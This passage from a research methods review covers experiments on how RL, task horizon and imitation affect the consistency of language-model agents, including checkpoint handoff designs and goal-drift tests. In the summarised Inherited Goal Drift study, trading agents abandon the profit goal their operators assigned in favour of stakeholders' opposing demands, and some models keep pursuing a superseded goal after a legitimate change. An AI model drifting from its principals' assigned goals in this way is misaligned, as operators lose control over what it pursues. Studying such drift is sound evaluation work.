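- A random reward is 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the answer.
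- An inverted reward gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to correct ones. It carries as much information as the true reward, with the sign reversed.
- A majority-incorrect reward gives 1 when the model's answer matches a wrong answer chosen by majority vote among the model's own answers. This should raise agreement between runs by design.

Only the random reward is a suitable control for a consistency study. This dispute is mainly about accuracy, so it doesn't settle how such rewards affect consistency. Answering that would require sampling the same paired situations at several temperatures, before and after random-reward training.

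#### Giving one copy another's rewards

Coin-flip rewards don't match the frequency of real rewards. Suppose a model succeeds in 95% of attempts and makes a group of eight attempts at each question. All eight succeed in 66% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups under GRPO because every reward equals the group average. With coin-flip rewards, all eight match in less than 1% of groups, so the control would get many more effective updates. A yoked control avoids this by giving a second copy of the model the rewards that the first copy earned, in the same order.

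*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) takes its design from a classic experiment with pairs of dogs. One dog could end an electric shock by pressing a panel, and its partner got the same shocks whatever it did. Schulz had copies of Qwen3-0.6B play a two-turn text game, answering A or B each turn. In each of eight pairs, one copy was rewarded 90% of the time after answering B and then A, and 10% of the time after any other sequence. The other copy got the same rewards as the first, whatever it answered.

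All the copies started from a model already trained to answer B and then A. During the game, the copies whose rewards depended on their answers gave that sequence in 98.6% of plays, compared with 15.5% for their twins. The twins most often answered A twice, in 58% of plays, because they still received a small penalty for answering B on the first turn. That penalty was the only part of their reward that depended on their answers, so they learned from it. Rewards in real RL stages often include penalties for length or bad formatting, and a tester who leaves those in place will have the same problem.

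Schulz then trained every copy on a new version of the game. The copies that had controlled their rewards gained 4.02 points more in expected net reward than their twins (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16) and did better in all eight pairs. Copies that had skipped the reward training learned about as fast as the twins. The advantage therefore came mostly from the benefit of informative rewards, since the uninformative ones did little harm.

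Another copy trained on the answers of a properly rewarded copy but got no rewards itself. This reproduced much of the benefit, which is direct evidence for the caveat that distillation can pass on an effect that a reward originally produced. In a second experiment, with 16 pairs of copies, both copies in each pair trained on identical prewritten answers and got the same number of rewards. Only one copy's rewards followed a particular sequence of answers, and that copy again learned faster. So the link between answer and reward had some effect beyond changing which answers the model practiced.

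The main outcome was learning speed, not success at a fixed moment or consistency. The counts from the game measure how repetitive each copy became, but only in one game with one-token answers. To test for consistency across situations, Schulz could give both copies a set of dissimilar choice problems before any further training and compare how often each copy's choices match across problems.

### Training models from scratch

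The dispute about contamination arises because nobody outside the lab that built a public model knows exactly what data it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models on data they controlled completely. They built each problem from a graph in which the nodes are quantities and the arrows show which quantities depend on which. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and a template supplies the surface story, such as one about a zoo or a school. A program converts the model's solution back into a graph and counts it as correct only if every step and the final answer are right. Pretraining, mid-training and RL each use separate data.

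In one experiment, researchers pretrained models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied RL with 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. On problems with up to 10 operations, RL raised the single-attempt success rate but never the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. RL on 11–14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised that share on harder problems, with reported gains of up to 42%.

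These models all had the same pretraining, RL algorithm and number of samples, so an ablation of "the RL stage" can succeed or fail depending on how hard the RL tasks are for the model being trained. This also matters for horizon experiments, because longer tasks are usually harder.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced part of the RL with mid-training on data similar to the RL tasks. With the same amount of compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. A comparison between RL and no RL would not have shown how much mid-training contributed.

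The study measured only success, but its problems would also suit a test of consistency. The researchers could build graphs with two equally valid solution routes, present each graph as both a zoo story and a school story, and record whether the model takes the same route in both. Since both routes are correct, the consistency score wouldn't depend directly on accuracy.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. During RL, a model learned to combine several small rewriting steps into one larger step. By the end, most of these larger steps applied rules that had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. The model was therefore reusing methods across problems, which is different from succeeding at them. However, the list of previously seen rules grows during training, so reuse would increase somewhat by chance. The study would need a baseline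 that draws rules at random from those the model has used, and a test on dissimilar problems.

Zhang and colleagues used problems that end after one response. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) builds a controlled environment for multi-turn tasks and covers training from pretraining onward, which is closer to what a study of long-horizon RL needs.

#### Rerunning a published recipe

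Results from tiny models may not carry over to real ones, but researchers outside the large laboratories can also rerun real training stages. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the official 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B with some documents replaced. Their control was the Allen Institute's published run, which used the same random seed and otherwise the same data. They then put both models through all the later training, consisting of SFT, DPO and two RLVR stages, with identical data, order and seeds.

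The researchers tested whether training on a document leaves a detectable trace in a model, so they measured the likelihood of texts, not success or consistency. Their procedure is still a useful template for ablations. They trained their own control through the later stages, rather than using the institute's published instruction-tuned model, so that its conditions would match. A consistency study could similarly train several copies of the DPO checkpoint with different versions of RLVR and test them all on paired situations. Testing the effect of horizon would require other data, since these RLVR stages also reward single responses.

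### Lengthening a task without making each step harder

To isolate the effect of horizon, a researcher needs tasks that require more decisions of the same kind, and the added steps must depend on earlier ones. Sixteen edits that each use the previous result make one long task, but renaming sixteen unrelated files is sixteen short tasks.

Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on retaining information, maintaining dependencies or recovering from errors across repeated interactions. In one of their examples, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the conversation. Neither the number of actions nor the elapsed time would describe that task well. A researcher should set the number of dependent steps a task requires and separately record how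 many steps each run took.

Errors compound, so longer tasks are harder to complete even if each step is no harder. The copy trained on long tasks will therefore receive fewer rewards at first.

Researchers can control length precisely by linking mathematics problems. *R-Horizon* (2025) replaces a number in one problem with an expression that depends on the previous answer. If the first answer is 7 and the second problem originally contained 12, the new version has "the first answer plus 5" in place of 12. A model that solved the first problem correctly then faces the original second problem.

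Even so, linking problems can make the individual steps harder. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school mathematics problems from GSM8K in a similar way. Before RL, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.79% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.54% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.06%. Assuming it solved the first problem in a chain as often as it solved single problems, it solved the second only about 42% of the time after getting the first right.

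Motwani and colleagues describe this with the equation

sⱼ = p σⱼ sⱼ₋₁

Here sⱼ is the probability that the reasoning is still correct after step j, p is the accuracy on a single problem, and σⱼ is the model's reliability in the additional skills needed at that length, such as keeping track of intermediate values. For the second problem, σ is about 0.51. These chains therefore differ in how much they require the model to track values, as well as in length. A researcher can check for this by measuring the success rate at each step among runs in which all earlier steps were correct. If the rate falls from one step to the next, the longer tasks also have harder steps.

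Selecting tasks can introduce a difference in the opposite direction. For training, *R-Horizon* kept only combinations with an expected accuracy above 25%. To meet this condition with two equally difficult problems, the model must solve each more than 50% of the time, but with four it must solve each more than about 71% of the time. The longer chains therefore tend to contain easier problems. This keeps training feasible, but the copies trained on different chain lengths also train on problems of different difficulty.

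### RL on longer tasks

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026, accepted at ICML) comes closest to isolating the effect of task length in RL. Its tasks had identical decision rules and reasoning but required different numbers of actions. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. Longer tasks gave the agent more chances to go wrong, so it found successful sequences less often. They also made it harder to work out which earlier decisions had led to success or failure.

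*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* covers Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Letting the agent combine several moves into one action stabilized training, as did dividing the overall goal into subgoals. Both changes shorten the horizon, and agents trained this way also did better on longer versions of the tasks without additional training.

This complicates the idea that only long episodes teach a model to handle long tasks. It doesn't contradict the claim about consistency, because completing a longer Sudoku is different from showing the same disposition in unlike situations. But the instability makes that claim harder to test, because if a copy trained on long episodes behaves erratically, the cause may be a training run that went wrong. A researcher should publish the reward curves and repeat each episode length with several seeds before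 attributing erratic behavior to horizon.

*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) uses the same definition of a correct Sudoku step, filling a blank cell with its only possible value, on puzzles that need at least 5, 10 or 15 steps. On the 15-step puzzles, agents trained with GRPO took more and more unnecessary turns as training went on. Agents trained with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the weights and favors those that earn more reward, stayed close to the minimum number of turns. Two copies of a model trained on tasks that need the same minimum number of steps can therefore have episodes of quite different lengths.

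Motwani and colleagues found that the order of training mattered. Their curriculum trained the model for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two problems, and so on up to chains of five. This raised accuracy on chains of two from 35.06% to 58.51%, compared with 39.42% after RL on single problems only. Accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.57% to 9.82%. RL on chains of five alone did not improve accuracy on long chains, and neither did RL on a random mixture of all five lengths, even with as much compute as the curriculum.

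Training on long chains alone brought no improvement because most groups of attempts gave the model nothing to learn from. At a success rate of 3.57%, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 25% of the time if all chains are equally hard. The model learns nothing from the other groups, because all their attempts earn the same reward. For single problems, about 78% of groups contain both a success and a failure. A horizon experiment that gives each copy the same number of training steps may therefore compare a copy that learned a great deal with one that hardly learned at all. If the second copy's consistency didn't change, that would be weak evidence about the effect of long-horizon RL.

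*R-Horizon* trained on longer problems more successfully, perhaps because its combinations had a reasonable chance of success from the beginning. The entries are average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks, first with ordinary problems and then with linked ones:

| RL training data | Single problems | Linked problems |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no further RL | 66.4% | 20.1% |
| Single problems | 74.3% | 21.3% |
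| Two linked problems | 76.1% | 36.5% |
| Four linked problems | 73.7% | 43.2% |
| Two linked problems, reward only if both answers are correct | 75.9% | 40.2% |

Longer training problems helped mainly on linked test problems. In the first three training conditions, the reward depended only on the last answer. Requiring both answers to be correct added 3.7 points on linked problems, so researchers who vary horizon should keep the reward rule constant. The starting model was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, so even the first row reflects some influence from RL.

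Training on short tasks is sometimes enough for models to solve longer ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used RL to train models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training on puzzles with three and four numbers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles within 32 attempts, and models solved around 40% of six-number puzzles. Kim and colleagues saw similar transfer from short to long tasks, but Motwani and colleagues saw hardly any from single problems. One possible reason for the difference is that a single school problem gives no practice in passing an answer on to another problem, whereas even a short Countdown puzzle requires the model to reuse intermediate results.

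Experiments with linked mathematics problems and Countdown puzzles are also limited because each episode is still a single response. They vary how many dependent steps the reasoning requires, but the model never has to act on the consequences of its earlier actions.

### SFT on longer demonstrations

Two further studies vary the length of the tasks used in SFT. They can't test whether rewarding final outcomes over long episodes changes a model, but they show what else changes when tasks get longer.

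Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, trained models on workflows of 4, 8 or 16 steps. At each step, the agent chose between two proposed actions, such as sorting or filtering a table, and wrote the matching tool call. The tools did all the calculations. With full information about the tables created so far, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on four-step workflows completed all 20 four-step tasks, 5 of 20 eight-step tasks and none of the 20 sixteen-step tasks.

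The model could evidently keep choosing actions for sixteen steps, and it failed because of the material that had accumulated by then. When the researchers hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next action, the same model completed all 20 eight-step tasks and 18 of the 20 sixteen-step ones. Hiding the other tables also hinted at which table mattered, so the improvement can't come only from having less to read.

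In a further test, the researchers trained models on sixteen-step tasks with the reduced display. For all three training seeds, the models completed 50 of 50 new tasks with that display and 0 of 50 with the full one, although the underlying tables and correct actions were the same. The result differed in ScienceWorld, a text-based environment for science tasks, where a larger model trained with a reduced display improved under both displays.

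Equalizing the amount of training is also difficult. For the smaller models, Nie and colleagues used 800 example actions at each workflow length, which meant 200 four-step, 100 eight-step or 50 sixteen-step workflows. The models trained on longer workflows were therefore trained on fewer different tasks, and the researchers warn that tokens and compute weren't equal either. Matching the number of workflows instead would give the model trained on sixteen-step workflows four times as many actions as the one trained on four-step workflows.

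Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, studied agents that work through a computer's command line. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate recordings made by DeepSeek-V3.2 and cut off every recording after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. Each trained model then tried every task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark eight times:

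| Training cutoff in tokens | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved 1–2 times | Tasks solved at least 6 times | Tasks solved 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

This study measured consistency across repeated runs as well as success. Much of the improvement in consistency between 4,000 and 12,000 tokens could follow from higher accuracy. The last two rows are more informative because their accuracy is almost equal. The model with the longest training recordings had fewer tasks that it solved in only one or two of eight runs, which suggests more repeatable behavior, but it also had fewer that it solved in all eight. These differences are only two or three tasks, so it isn't clear that either model was more consistent.

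The agents' persistence also changed with the length of the recordings. Agents trained on the shortest recordings tended to stop too early. When the length rose from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, the average successful run grew from 10.8 to 12.7 rounds of interaction, without any gain in successful attempts. Dang and colleagues interpret this as over-persistence, in which the agent keeps acting when it no longer needs to. An observer might mistake this for stronger pursuit of a goal.

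The longer recordings also contained different material, because cutting a recording at 4,000 tokens removes many of the later stages, where the teacher checks its work and recovers from errors. When the researchers first trained on short recordings and then used only the long continuations that were most predictable to the model, successful attempts at 16,000 tokens rose from 110 to 126, and the number of tasks solved at least six times rose from 9 to 14. The maximum length was the same, so the choice and order of the material mattered. The student may also have copied some of its persistence from DeepSeek-V3.2, in which case the result would reflect the teacher's training more than the length of the recordings.

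### Adding a consistency measure to a horizon experiment

None of these studies measured how consistently a model's disposition carries over between unlike situations. Most could add a suitable measurement to the models they already have:

| Study | Training | What it measured | Additional measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | RL | Success and training stability | Whether models trained on short and long puzzles handle irreversible moves alike in puzzles and web tasks |
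| *Agentic ESOpt* | RL and evolution strategies | Success per step and number of turns | Whether agents that take extra turns in Sudoku also do so in other tasks |
| Motwani and colleagues | RL | Success | Whether the model rechecks earlier answers equally often in mathematics and in other kinds of chains |
| *R-Horizon* | RL | Success | Whether the model gives the same answer to a problem alone, second in a chain and fourth |
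| *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* | RL | Success | Whether the model prefers the same solution method in puzzles that allow several |
| Nie and colleagues | SFT | Success and accuracy of single actions | How often the model chooses the same action under both displays, including wrong actions |
| Dang and colleagues | SFT | Success and its repeatability | Whether the agent also continues too long in tasks outside the command line |

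An experiment to test this would use RL, several seeds and tasks whose steps are equally hard at every length. The number of actions and the number of episodes can't both be equal across task lengths, so the researcher should run the experiment twice, holding a different one constant each time. A difference in consistency that appears in both versions is unlikely to come from the amount of practice alone.

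The comparison can also keep task length fixed. Two copies of a model train on the same sixteen-step tasks, and an automatic check gives a reward after every fourth step. For one copy, each reward counts only toward the four actions before it. For the other, the training procedure adds up the four rewards and credits the total to all sixteen actions. Both copies face the same tasks, accumulated material and checks, but they differ in how far back the rewards reach, which is the feature that supposedly makes a model pursue one outcome.

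The copy with long-range credit will probably learn more slowly, because each action's credit also depends on twelve actions from other parts of the task. The researcher should report both copies' capability throughout training, and train the slower copy long enough to show that it has learned the tasks. If that copy then made more consistent choices across unlike situations with matched controls, this would be evidence that long-range reward affects consistency, which comparing short and long tasks can't provide.

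## Testing two checkpoints from the same mid-task state

Two checkpoints that differ only in their RL stage can start the same task and still be tested under different conditions, because each one's early actions determine what it encounters later. Suppose an office assistant has to match a set of invoices and then pay them. One checkpoint matches them correctly and reaches the payment step with a clean list. The other overwrites a column and spends ten steps on error messages before it gets there. A tester who records whether each one asks before paying is observing them in two different situations.

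A competent agent can look more consistent just because its runs go wrong less often. Suppose both checkpoints ask before paying in 95% of runs that have gone smoothly and in 50% of runs that have gone wrong. Runs go wrong 10% of the time for the RL checkpoint and 60% of the time for the SFT checkpoint. The RL checkpoint then asks in 90.5% of all runs and the SFT checkpoint in 68%. Two runs of the same task agree on whether to ask 83% of the time for the RL checkpoint and 56% of the time for the SFT checkpoint. Both checkpoints behave the same way in each situation, and RL has only made runs go wrong less often.

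That still counts toward the total effect of RL, and a company deploying the model would welcome it. But it isn't evidence of a more stable disposition, and the advantage could disappear when the trouble comes from something other than the agent's own mistakes, such as a faulty tool.

### Why the tasks that both checkpoints reach are a selected sample

Scoring each checkpoint only in the runs where it reached the payment can make two equally cautious checkpoints look different. Suppose there are 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, and both checkpoints, when they reach the payment, ask before paying in 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. The RL checkpoint reaches the payment in 48 easy and 40 hard tasks, and the SFT checkpoint in 40 easy and 5 hard ones. In those runs, the RL checkpoint asks 76% of the time and the SFT checkpoint 87%. The SFT checkpoint looks more cautious because most of its hard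 tasks ended before the payment and were not scored.

Keeping only the tasks that both checkpoints reach removes this error, but leaves at most 45 tasks, nearly all of them easy. If RL changes behavior mainly in hard tasks, the comparison will miss it. The two checkpoints also still arrive with different histories and numbers of steps left. Since training affects which tasks a checkpoint reaches, selecting tasks this way again conditions on a result of training.

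### How checkpoint handoff works

Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, avoid the problem by letting one checkpoint start a task and another finish it. They call the one that starts the reacher and the one that finishes the solver. Their procedure for ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, has five steps:

1. The reacher acts alone for up to 48 steps.
2. After each action, a program checks whether the task is now exactly two actions from success. It tries every permitted action, then every permitted action after that. It rejects the state if a single action would finish the task and accepts it if some pair of actions would.
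3. At the first accepted state, the reacher stops. If it never gets to one, the run counts as a failure whichever solver would have followed.
4. The researchers reset the environment and replay the reacher's actions to rebuild the state. They do this once for each solver and check that the observations, permitted actions and prompt match the recording.
5. Each solver continues from its own copy, with the same history and exactly two actions left.

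REACH is the share of runs in which a reacher arrives at such a state. SOLVE is the share of those states from which a solver completes the task. The overall success rate for a reacher and solver pair is REACH multiplied by SOLVE.

Take an invented case in which the RL checkpoint arrives in 60% of runs and the SFT checkpoint in 10%. From any of these states, the RL checkpoint completes the task 80% of the time and the SFT checkpoint 50%. The four possible pairs succeed at these rates:

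| Reacher | SFT solver | RL solver | Gain from the RL solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| RL | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

As with crossed scaffolds, the interaction is the difference between the two gains, 0.18 − 0.03 = 0.15, which here equals the gap in REACH times the gap in SOLVE, 0.5 × 0.3. It is positive because a better solver helps more often when more runs reach a state to solve from. It doesn't mean that the RL checkpoint is specially suited to states it produced, since the RL solver's advantage is 30 points on every state.

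An ordinary evaluation would report only 0.05 and 0.48. How the 0.43 difference divides between reaching and solving depends on which is switched first. If the solver is switched first, 0.03 comes from solving and 0.40 from reaching. If the reacher is switched first, 0.18 comes from solving and 0.25 from reaching. It's therefore better to report REACH and SOLVE themselves than a percentage share for each.

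#### Why the second checkpoint has to act live

Splicing together the checkpoints' complete recorded runs can't replace running each checkpoint from the shared state, though it would take less compute. Gonuguntla (2026) shows why in *The Replay Gap*, using two Qwen3 models on software-repair tasks. She rebuilt the state partway through a run and had either the same model or the other one continue. When the other model took over at the 30% point, its first action differed from the recorded one in about three quarters of cases. Splicing missed all three successes that followed a switch and predicted two that didn't happen, though successes were very rare in this study.

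Testers need a control in which each model continues its own run. Even at temperature zero, the smaller model departed from its own recorded run in more than 90% of these continuations, and the larger model did so in about half. Without that control, a tester would attribute all the divergence after a switch to the change of model. Liu and Qian's design includes the control as the pairs in which one checkpoint plays both roles.

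### What Liu and Qian found

Their second benchmark, TravelPlanner, asks an agent to gather travel information and write an itinerary. They used 180 tasks and pairs of SFT and RL checkpoints at three sizes from the Agent-STAR training project. TravelPlanner has no check for how far a run is from success, so they cut each run just before the reacher's last response and gave the solver up to four responses. For ALFWorld, they used one pair of 7-billion-parameter checkpoints from another project, SkillRL. They ran 30 tasks with four seeds each in rooms held out from training (the unseen split), then repeated the experiment with 30 tasks in rooms that appeared in training (the seen split).

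The entries are success rates, with the reacher named first and the solver second:

| Test | SFT, SFT | SFT, RL | RL, SFT | RL, RL | Interaction in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.1% | 14.4% | 7.8% | 33.9% | 17.8 (9.4 to 26.1) |
| TravelPlanner, 3 billion | 12.2% | 24.4% | 22.2% | 48.9% | 14.4 (6.1 to 22.8) |
| TravelPlanner, 7 billion | 20.0% | 29.4% | 38.9% | 58.9% | 10.6 (0.6 to 20.6) |
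| ALFWorld, seen split | 5.0% | 9.2% | 43.3% | 65.0% | 17.5 (6.7 to 27.5) |
| ALFWorld, unseen split | 5.8% | 12.5% | 48.3% | 79.2% | 24.2 (13.3 to 35.0) |

The interaction is positive in all five rows. It shrinks as the TravelPlanner models get larger, but the intervals overlap too much to call that a trend. The TravelPlanner cut comes wherever the reacher's run happened to end, so those three rows can't separate REACH from SOLVE.

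ALFWorld can. On the unseen split, the two reachers produced 115 states between them:

| Reacher | REACH | States | SFT solver completes | RL solver completes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.3% | 16 | 43.8% | 93.8% |
| RL | 82.5% | 99 | 58.6% | 96.0% |

RL improved both abilities. The RL solver's lead was at least as large on states that the SFT checkpoint produced, so it can't be due to the RL checkpoint leaving itself easier states. Of the 115 states, the RL solver alone completed 45 and the SFT solver alone completed none. On the seen split, the RL solver still led by 76.1% to 49.6%, but the SFT solver alone completed 10 states.

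In 102 of the 104 runs where the SFT checkpoint failed to arrive, it was stuck in a loop, repeating actions that changed nothing. Extra steps hardly helped. On the seen split, it arrived in 15.8% of runs with 48 steps, while the RL checkpoint arrived in 47.5% with 8. A tester who measured how similar its actions were from step to step might have called the SFT checkpoint the more consistent one.

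Dropping the runs that never arrived changes the question being tested, and in the same data it also reverses the sign of the estimated interaction. If the tester keeps only the states that each reacher produced, the RL solver leads by 50.0 points on SFT states and 37.4 on RL states, so the interaction is −12.6 instead of +24.2. The interval is wide (−45.8 to 22.7) because the 16 SFT states come from only six tasks, so this isn't evidence of a real negative interaction.

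Liu and Qian also tried to predict the interaction from parts measured elsewhere. For each of six task types, they multiplied the REACH gap on the unseen split by the SOLVE gap on the seen split, then averaged the six products. This gave 20.7 points, compared with the observed 24.2. The agreement is partly luck, since the errors for individual task types ranged from −12 to +25 and largely cancelled out.

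#### What released checkpoints leave open

Using released checkpoints means the tester doesn't have to train any models, but has to accept whatever contrast the developers created. SkillRL builds a library of reusable skills during training, so its RL checkpoint differs from its SFT checkpoint in more than the reward. Each checkpoint comes from a single training run, and all of them belong to the Qwen family. None of the pairs varies episode length, so the results compare agentic RL with SFT, not long-horizon RL with short-horizon RL.

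The two-action limit also makes SOLVE a narrow measure. In one task, the SFT solver was already holding a pencil and had to put it on a shelf. It used its two actions to look around and walk to the shelf, and a third might have been enough to finish the task.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after multi-turn RL and found a less uniform advantage. From identical states taken from both models' runs, the RL version chose the better next action in only 42.8% of states in FrozenLake, a grid-navigation game, and 46.8% in a programming task. In states that followed an error inserted by the researchers, those figures were 65.7% and 67.3%. The RL version also completed the task more often from those error states, at 51.3% versus 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% versus 22.9% in programming. RL seems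 to have improved recovery from errors more than ordinary decisions. A test that used only states without inserted errors would not have shown this difference, nor would one that let each model reach its own states.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) measured whether an agent keeps to its assigned goal, which is different from whether it completes a task. The agent runs a simulated hedge fund, buying and selling stocks each quarter. Its system prompt sets the goal of maximizing profit and ignoring emissions, but stakeholders send messages pressing it to do the opposite. The drift score is 0 if all the money is in stocks that serve the assigned goal and 1 if all of it is in stocks that serve the opposing goal.

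They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, and Qwen3-235B. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with and without a thinking mode. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very near zero, so those models looked equally steady when judged on their own runs.

The researchers then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each model continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking continued the drift and generally made it worse. With thinking enabled, Gemini and Claude usually named the correct goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to that goal.

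In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to cut emissions first and switch to profit once the fund had met a target. The new model took over from GPT-4o-mini 10 steps after the switch was due. When the emissions phase had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within 10 steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the stocks already in the fund.

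Some of that drift could come from misunderstanding the instructions. Menon and colleagues had already added a line to the system prompt saying that the budget included existing investments, and they repeated the first takeover test without that line to measure its effect. The line helped most with GPT-5-mini, which kept fully to the goal only with it. It made little or no difference for most other models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more with it. So unclear instructions explain part of one model's drift but not the general pattern.

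A model's own history can mislead it too. When the researchers reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and Claude without thinking consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The GPT and Gemini models and Claude with thinking switched to the new one.

These results don't isolate the effect of training, because the models come from different developers. The thinking and non-thinking versions of Gemini and Claude share model identifiers, so they probably differ in mode rather than weights. The first takeover test also uses a single inherited run, so its ten seeds count as one situation. In a second environment, where the agent had to put insured patients first in an emergency-room queue, most models recovered well from the same kind of takeover, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably.

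### A proposed test of return to the assigned goal

A handoff test could measure consistency by starting two checkpoints from one training history in the same mid-task states, where work has already gone off course, and counting how often each returns to the assigned goal. This test is a proposal. Menon and colleagues measured whether models returned to a goal, but they compared different model families, while Zhu and colleagues compared one model before and after RL but measured task success.

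*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also comes close to this test, in a different way. Its agents take over a computer task up to 25 steps after someone else's uncorrected mistake, without being warned about it. Fine-tuning one model on successful recoveries raised the share of inherited errors it noticed from 19.9% to 35.2%. The model also succeeded more often on tasks with a clean start, so some of the improvement may be general skill. But skill at clean starts doesn't guarantee recovery. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of tasks from scratch on a related benchmark but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

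The proposed test would go as follows:

1. Choose several unlike settings, each with an assigned goal and a tempting alternative. Assign each goal in half of the runs, so that a model that simply prefers low emissions doesn't get credit for returning to them.
2. Collect off-course states from both checkpoints in equal numbers, and some from an unrelated model. Save matching on-course states as well.
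3. Rebuild each state for both checkpoints and let each continue many times. If their message formats differ, convert the history into each one's own format, as *AndroidFlux* (2026) does for phone-operating agents.
4. Decide beforehand what counts as a return. In the trading task, score new purchases and old holdings separately, because a model may correct one and leave the other.
5. Run every state again with an explicit instruction to get back to the assigned goal. A checkpoint that fails even then may lack the skill. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) draws a similar line between an agent's tendency to recover and its ability to.
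6. Include states in which the user has legitimately changed the goal, where going back would be a mistake.

A tester can use each checkpoint's behavior in on-course states as the baseline for its behavior in off-course states. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) similarly scores each model's recovery from a fault against the same model's run without the fault, so a model that couldn't finish the task even without the fault doesn't count as failing to recover.

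Invented return rates show what the settings and the changed-goal states add:

| Checkpoint | Returns in trading | Returns in the hospital queue | Wrongly goes back after a legitimate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| After RL, case A | 85% | 25% | 10% |
| After RL, case B | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| After RL, case C | 85% | 80% | 10% |

A tester who ran only the trading task couldn't tell the three cases apart. In case A, the improvement is limited to one setting. In case B, the model returns in every setting, but only because it keeps following whatever the first instruction said. Case C fits a general disposition to pursue the assigned goal, but the tester would still need the fifth step to rule out a gain in skill.

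The length of the continuation could change the result. In Zhu and colleagues' FrozenLake test, the RL version solved slightly fewer tasks than its starting model when both had a quarter of the usual turns (28.7% against 30.3%, with eight attempts per task), but clearly more when both had the full number (72.4% against 61.6%). The tester should therefore try at least two lengths. Gonuguntla points out that the history also carries the style of the model that wrote it, so the tester should report return rates on a checkpoint's own histories separately from those on the other checkpoint's.

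Alongside the return rates, the tester should report how often each checkpoint goes off course on its own. Suppose the RL checkpoint goes off course in 10% of runs and returns in 60% of those, while the SFT checkpoint goes off course in 40% and returns in 50% of those. The RL checkpoint then finishes on the assigned goal in 96% of runs and the SFT checkpoint in 80%. If the SFT checkpoint went off course in only 10% of runs but still returned in 50% of those, it would finish on the goal in 95%. Nearly all of the 16-point difference therefore comes from how often the checkpoints go off course. Whether that reflects skill or disposition depends on why they do so. Misreading a figure is a failure of skill, but giving in to a stakeholder's message may not be.

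## A complete study worked through with numbers

The study in this section and its results are invented. Only the findings credited to named sources are real. The study tests whether RL on long episodes makes a model behave more consistently across different situations than RL on short episodes does, and whether imitation has the same effect.

A research group starts from one checkpoint, a 7-billion-parameter model that has had SFT on office tasks but no RL. The group makes twelve copies and trains three in each of four arms:

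| | Four-step episodes | Sixteen-step episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the starting model's own successes | short imitation | long imitation |
| RL with a reward for the final outcome | short RL | long RL |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of using RL instead of imitation, and comparing the columns gives the effect of a longer horizon. The interaction is how much larger the effect of a longer horizon is under RL than under imitation. The three runs in an arm differ only in their random seed, which sets the order of the tasks and the randomness in training.

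Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a similar two-by-two layout to look for the source of cognitive biases in language models. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination, and scored 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, also differed in size and architecture, so the pretraining comparison includes those differences. The invented study avoids this problem because all twelve copies start from the same weights.

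### What the arms have in common

In both kinds of episode, each step uses the result of the previous one. The group has checked that the starting model gets each step right 95% of the time if all earlier steps were right, so the long tasks have more steps, but not harder ones.

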